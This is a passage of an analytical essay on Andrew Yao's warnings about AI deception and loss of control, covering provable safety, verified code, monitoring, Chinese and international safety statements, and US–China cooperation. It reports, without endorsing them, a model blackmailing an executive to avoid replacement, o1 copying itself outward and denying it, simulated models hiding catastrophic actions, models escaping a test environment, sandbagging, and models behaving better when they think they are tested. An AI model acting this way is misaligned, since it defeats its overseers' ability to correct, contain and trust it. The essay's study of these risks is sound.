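
### Harms, storms and second dams

The specification for the dam does not mention people camping on the riverbed below, who could drown in a sudden release. An engineer can add them but cannot be sure she has thought of everything else. Sifakis gives the example of a car that avoids every collision but holds up an ambulance. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that researchers should not begin with requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct". According to the education writer Stephen Downes, who quotes the paper, they point to "easier and very well-specified challenges" such as cybersecurity, privacy and the protection of critical infrastructure.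 This is a good reply where the harm has to pass through a computer system, as with stolen nuclear codes. It is weaker against deception, the danger Yao stressed in June 2025, because a perfectly secure connection can still transmit lies.

World models are also incomplete. A storm might raise the water by 4 centimetres an hour, or a tree trunk might jam the gates. Designers can allow wider margins and add sensors that trigger a safe shutdown when conditions no longer fit the model, much as the Venice signatories proposed. But wider margins reduce the amount of water the reservoir can store, and sensors only help with departures from the model that somebody expected.

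Finally, safe parts may not combine into a safe whole. If another operator builds a second dam upstream and proves it safe in the same way, opening its gates may send down more water than the first dam's world model allows for. The lower dam could then overflow even though both proofs are correct. Sifakis raised the same problem with driving, where a car may perform each manoeuvre reliably and still be unsafe when it performs several in a row. Engineers can address this by listing everything each proof requires of neighbouring parts and proving that those parts meet the requirements. This is feasible for two dams on one river, but it is hard to see who would draw up the list for thousands of AI agents from different companies that meet on the open internet.

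### Independent assessment, liability and monitoring

Since most AI systems will go into use without a proof of safety, Sifakis wants people other than their developers to judge whether they are safe. In the October 2026 interview he called it unacceptable for developers to make that decision, and he opposed assessment bodies set up by AI companies. In his view, developers should not use an unsafe system, and they should be liable if it causes harm, even if they say it acted autonomously or was too clever to predict. He did not want to slow AI down, and suspected that some companies advertise their agents' hacking skills to put pressure on governments and the public.

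Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it applies after harm has occurred. It is better suited to accidents such as a robotaxi injuring a pedestrian than to the disasters Yao has in mind, after which there might be no functioning courts. Independent assessment is useful in both cases, and it complements mathematical proof because an assessor can check a proof without trusting the developer who supplied it.

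Gong Ke, a Chinese scientist and educator, is more sceptical of strict demands. In 财新网's *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一，不发展才是最大的不安全* (2026), also from October, he says that people cannot stop moving forward because they insist on absolute safety. He would rather build ethical rules into engineering, adapt regulation quickly, and monitor models throughout their life cycle. 招, 刘 and 孔 (2026) report in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* that several scholars at a Beijing forum in July 2026 also thought absolute safety was hard to reach and aimed to reduce risk as far as possible.

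A conditional proof can still be worth demanding, even though Gong is right that no proof delivers absolute safety, as the dam shows. Monitoring also has a weakness, because someone has to notice a fault in time to correct it. At the same forum Zeng Yi, a researcher at Renmin University, said that his team had catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models. He concluded that many risks had yet to surface. Gong's approach seems reasonable for mistakes that people can undo, but it gives little reassurance where a single failure could be irreversible.

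### Proofs about code

A proof about code can show, for example, that a program never crashes with a memory error, whatever input it receives. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI is now taking over much of this work. Tegmark reported in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% within a year. This is progress on the "well-specified challenges" that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to tackle first.

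These proofs do not carry over to the behaviour of an AI model. The software that runs a language model reads the parameters as data and multiplies them by numbers that represent the prompt. An engineer can prove that the software multiplies correctly and never crashes. If she then replaces the parameters of a harmless model with those of a malicious one of the same shape, the proof still holds. All the behaviour that worries Yao depends on the parameters, which the proof treats as arbitrary numbers.

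Verified code could still help contain a model. During an internal evaluation in 2026, two OpenAI models reportedly broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A proof could rule out whole classes of flaws in the software that isolates such an environment. It would not prevent an escape if someone connected the environment to the internet by mistake, unless the proof also covered the environment's settings.

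Another approach is to let the network write a program and then use only the program. Tegmark calls this "vericoding", and his team was applying it to the messaging app Signal. At the time of his 2025 talk, AI produced code with a valid proof in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The code's author need not be trustworthy, because a checker of about 300 lines can reject any proof that fails. This fits Yao's July 2026 advice to researchers to treat AI as a partner that may make mistakes and to build mechanisms for filtering them out.

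Vericoding works only for tasks that a conventional program can do and whose requirements somebody can write down. A verified program can sort invoices without the network that wrote it, but nobody knows how to write one that could replace a tutor or a negotiator. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people can extract a larger share of their knowledge in this way. If he is right, the most powerful systems might be easier to control than today's.

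## Deception, human control and cooperation, 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet prove that a large AI model is safe, so control depends partly on institutions that can test models and act on the results. Concordia AI reports that Yao gave the keynote, on China's technical safety teams, at the launch of CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and its launch took place alongside the AI Action Summit.

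### Yao's place in CnAISDA

Two of the network's eight founding members are Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. The Qi Zhi Institute also co-hosted the launch. Singer and colleagues name him as one of four notable people involved in building CnAISDA. When they wrote in June 2025, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models, though several of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the party supported it largely for that reason.

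The launch document's six proposals combined a central role for the United Nations with cooperation among national safety institutes. It called for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading, joint work against terrorists who use AI, and scientific agreement on red lines. Both the English and Chinese versions mentioned existential risks to humans. The Chinese version called only for early warnings, while the English version proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose such risks, which is a harder commitment because someone has to set the thresholds in advance.

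In July 2025 Yao took part in the first plenary session on safety at WAIC, organised by CnAISDA. A Chinese planning official publicly confirmed there that the government supported CnAISDA. Twenty-two Chinese companies endorsed an updated set of voluntary commitments released at the session, but Concordia AI notes that these never define the "frontier" risks that companies promise to prevent.

### The June 2025 speech

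Yao gave his fullest account of deception on 23 June 2025, at a Tsinghua forum on the ethics of AI. 李 (2025), who attended for China Youth Daily, reports that he opened by asking whether people would still be able to control AGI as its abilities grew. He described two threats to survival. The first was that the advances in biology that had just won a Nobel Prize could help someone create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, against which immune systems might be defenceless. The second was loss of control. Yao said that AI systems were becoming more like people, and that some had already shown a talent for deception and insight into human nature.

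The best-known line from the speech comes from the South China Morning Post's report of 24 June, which MIRI quotes: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Intelligence lets a system work out what people believe and how to change it, but the system also needs a reason to deceive them, such as a goal that its overseers would block if they knew about it. So the prediction holds if alignment fails, or if people give a system a goal that requires deceit. Yao's conclusion was less fatalistic than the quotation suggests. According to 李, he said that today's models were not yet brazen enough to destroy the world, but that people had to get the problem under control in the long run.

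He offered two remedies. The first was to use game theory to align AI's behaviour with human interests. 李 gives no details, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues published an idea in 2017 that shows how this can work. Suppose an AI wants whatever its user wants, and is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI lets the user decide, and she knows which value is correct, she will allow the action when it is worth +4 and switch the AI off when it is worth −6, so the average is +2. The AI therefore has a reason to let her keep control of the off switch. That reason disappears if the AI is already certain what she wants, and it weakens if she often makes mistakes.

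The second remedy, which Yao called more reliable and more thorough, was provably safe AGI, in which every step meets a mathematical standard of absolute safety. He said nobody should build any system that might go wrong. This goes well beyond Jin's account of an interview Yao gave a month later, in which Yao offered governance as the answer to the lack of guarantees. Taken literally, Yao's earlier statement would rule out every large model in use today. He may have been describing what the approach would require, and the report does not show him asking governments to impose it.

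The philosopher Zhao Tingyang objected at the same forum that people have done all the evil on Earth, so an AI aligned with human values might become dangerous by imitating them. This is a good argument against copying human behaviour. It is weaker if alignment means making a system do what its users intend, since users can intend better behaviour than their own, though it still applies if the user is malicious. Zhao thought the important issue was whether people kept the ability to control AI, which is close to Yao's opening question.

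### The blackmail experiment

According to press coverage of the speech, Yao also cited a model that had threatened a manager to avoid being shut down. 李 does not mention this, but the example probably came from an experiment by the American company Anthropic. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic had instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new model shared its values and was more capable, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

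A few days before Yao spoke, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. It fits his example slightly better because the blackmail target was an executive. In the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 96% of runs and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%, so the behaviour was not limited to one developer's models.

The researchers had arranged the May test so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had more options, it usually chose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% is therefore the chance of blackmail in a very unusual situation. To estimate the chance in ordinary use, one would have to multiply that figure by the chance that such a situation arises, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment does show that a model trained to be helpful and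 harmless can act against the people in charge of it without anyone telling it to.

Artificial tests can also understate a danger. In the June study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference, but the result is still a reason to distrust good behaviour in tests that a model can recognise.

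The blackmail better supports Yao's worry about control. It was not strictly deception, because the affair was real within the story and the model made its threat openly. OpenAI's model o1 is a closer example of deception. Urbain (2025) recounts in *在压力测试场景中,人工智能有可能会威胁其创造者* that o1 tried to copy itself to outside servers and denied it when caught. He adds that, at that time, such deception appeared only when researchers deliberately put models in extreme situations.

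### Evidence from Yao's institutes and from 2026

*Nuclear Deployed* (March 2025), a study with contributors from two of Yao's institutes, had already tested for deception. Xu Wei, vice dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, was one of its senior researchers. The team ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 leading models made decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. The scenarios sometimes forced a model to choose among being helpful, harmless and honest. The team did not prompt the models to do harm, but many chose a catastrophic action on their own and then tried to cover it up, according to Concordia AI.

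Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous and more inclined to deceive. This supports Yao's claim that deception grows with intelligence, but only as a tendency among 12 models, which also differed in their training. The scenarios were more varied than the blackmail test, which had one kind of victim and one kind of threat, so the finding is less likely to be a quirk of one story. But these were simulations too, and a model may treat a fictional war as fiction.

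MIRI reports that by September 2026 the Chinese standards body TC260 had listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models. TC260 also covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, or broke out of containment. The reports of models breaking out matter most for the objection that the evidence is staged, because a model that gets into another company's computers has really broken in, even if the exercise began as a test.

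In 2026, Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said that his team had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and found a human counterpart for every one. He concluded that AI learns these behaviours from human data. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* prints his remarks. The match is suggestive, but human misconduct is so varied that almost any misconduct by an AI would resemble some form of it.

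### The Shanghai Consensus

In July 2025, a month after his speech, Yao signed the Shanghai Consensus at the fourth IDAIS meeting. Other signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They warned that future systems may deceive people and escape human control, and said that some systems already show "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety measures. Concordia AI points out that earlier IDAIS statements had described such risks as largely in the future.

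The signatories made three demands. Developers of the most advanced AI should give assurances that their systems are safe. Countries should commit to red lines for the behaviour of AI systems, and be able to verify that others respect them. More money should go into AI that is safe by design, so that safety does not depend on filters added afterwards.

The first two demands are harder to meet if models can recognise tests. A red line for behaviour also has to cover what a system would do when nobody is watching, which an inspector cannot observe directly. This is a strong reason for the third demand, although research on safe design will take time that the first two were meant to provide.

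### The London statement

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, focused instead on people who use AI to attack others. Yao attended, and Tsinghua AIR reports that the participants signed the resulting document. They expected that, within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that had belonged to states. They wrote that some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide. They thought biological attacks were further off, but noted that within two years AI had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems.

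| Area | Demands on cyberattacks | Demands on biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Leading AI countries build their own capacity to test models. Dangerous abilities trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay, under a legal agreement. | The same countries test how much models help both experts and novices. Authorities get early access to high-risk systems, with levels of oversight like those for laboratories. |
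| Access | Trusted defenders get the strongest models first. Developers check users' identities and monitor misuse. | Only vetted users get the most dangerous capabilities and data until defences improve. Developers strengthen refusals and monitoring. |
| Open models | Delays matter most here, because nobody can recall a published model. | Developers filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Governments help secure the riskiest data on pathogens. |
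| Cooperation | Governments and companies share signs of attacks and newly found weaknesses, including across borders. | Countries coordinate mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. |
| Defence | Governments protect critical infrastructure now and pay for safer software, including formal verification. | Governments invest in detecting, containing and responding to attacks, without advancing offensive research. |

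These demands are more specific than those made in Shanghai, and people can support many of them without agreeing on whether AI will ever have goals of its own. Hospitals, for example, need protection from AI-driven attacks either way. The signatories mentioned loss of control only near the end, as a later danger of which current cybersecurity problems should serve as a warning. They also argued that the Chernobyl disaster still holds back nuclear power, although modern reactors are far safer. That argument should appeal to people who mainly want AI to succeed.

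### Two open letters from 2025

Two other international appeals appeared in the autumn of 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed it, according to DigiChina. The other, the Statement on Superintelligence, called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Zeng later said that he, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark had all backed this statement. (Xue is a policy scholar at Tsinghua who also signed the Shanghai Consensus.)

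Neither account shows whether Yao signed. Endorsing the red-lines call would have been a small step for him, since he had signed similar demands in Beijing and Shanghai. Endorsing the ban would have been a larger step, because it would cover a whole class of AI from the outset, whereas the Venice statement would have let governments stop the training of a particular model until its developers had made their case.

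### People and AI as teams

At WAIC in July 2026, Yao instead emphasized teamwork between people and AI. China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026) reports his conversation with Gilles Brassard, a pioneer of quantum cryptography. Yao said that applying AI to almost any field could produce surprising results, and that the key question was how people could form better teams with AI tools. He warned that AI would keep raising the standard for publishable research, and that even MIT and Tsinghua would stay at the forefront only if their teachers and students adapted quickly. At another forum, he predicted major breakthroughs in education within three to five years and called people and AI members of a team.

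Singer and colleagues quote him as saying of AI at WAIC two years earlier that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He had not necessarily stopped worrying. The 2025 speech was for a forum on ethics, while these remarks came at events on science and universities, and he had been at the London meeting only three months before. But he does not seem to have explained how the two ideas fit together. People rely on a teammate partly because they believe what it tells them, and a deceptive model would exploit that trust.

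Xi Jinping had opened the conference the day before the conversation with Brassard. According to MIRI, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes this as his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. Xi also asked how people could get along with thinking machines.

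Yao and Xi both stress human control, early warning and working alongside AI, but they differ on remedies. In his 2025 speech, Yao looked to alignment and mathematics, whereas Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans. The overlap is no evidence that Yao influenced Xi. Chinese policy has long required AI to be "controllable", and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, offers another explanation for the change in tone. She argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns.

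### How others use his words

MIRI, which wants governments to coordinate on the dangers of superhuman AI, quotes Yao's statement about deception in a memo on China's willingness to cooperate. The quote is good evidence that a prominent Chinese scientist shares the worry, but weaker evidence of the Chinese government's position, even though MIRI introduces him as one of the leaders of CnAISDA. MIRI leaves out his remark that current models have not reached the dangerous stage.

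At a discussion on Capitol Hill in late April 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and whether Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of "existential risks". Zeng, who was on the panel with Xue, agreed with the warnings. Yao's phrase gives no probability, so quoting it beside Hinton's estimate may make the two seem to agree more about the odds than they do.

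The reaction in Washington had little to do with the science. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", as Pekingnology records.

### Whether a shared danger is enough

Bessent's reply illustrates what Dong Ting had described seven months earlier in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an essay that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy republished. Dong asks why warnings about survival have not united the world. A nuclear bomb has a measurable blast, but nobody can show conclusively which danger from AI is the greatest, so each state can promote the definition that suits it. In her account, the United States stresses existential risks from frontier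 models, which puts its own companies at the centre; Europe stresses ethics, where it has regulatory experience; and China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

Yao does not fit neatly into this scheme. He has signed some statements that refer to existential risk and others that refer to a global public good, often alongside Western scientists, which suggests the ideas are more than national slogans. But Dong's objection does not depend on scientists being insincere, because a government can use an honest warning for its own ends. She accepts that technical research and practical safeguards are necessary, but considers a single worldwide framework neither achievable nor necessary. She would rather let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another.

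The usual reply is that both sides share the danger. Xue told Sanders that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) also argues that the two countries have a common interest, and proposes joint risk assessments, coordination against malicious users, and more academic exchange.

A common interest may still not be enough to make states cooperate. Suppose a state that races ahead alone gains 10 points and its rival loses 10, and each state that races also causes 6 points of expected damage to both. If neither races, both score 0. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores −16. If both race, the advantages cancel out and each scores −12. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the expected damage is 12 points instead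 of 6, a state that races alone scores −2, and not racing is better whatever the other state does.

So a shared danger is enough to restrain states only if they believe it outweighs the advantage of being first. Expected damage is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, and nobody can yet establish the probability, which is where Dong's objection is strongest. The example also shows why Yao and his co-signatories keep asking for verification and penalties, which can make racing unattractive even to a government that doubts the danger.

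Cooperation is easier when neither side has to give up much of its lead. Several of the London proposals meet this condition, since sharing signs of an attack or screening DNA orders does little to slow anyone's AI development. Delaying the release of open models is harder, because China's position in AI depends heavily on them. In February 2025, Fu Ying disagreed with Bengio about openness, arguing that it makes problems easier to find, even if it also makes misuse easier. Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in his WAIC speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, sees open-source AI as a rare chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology.
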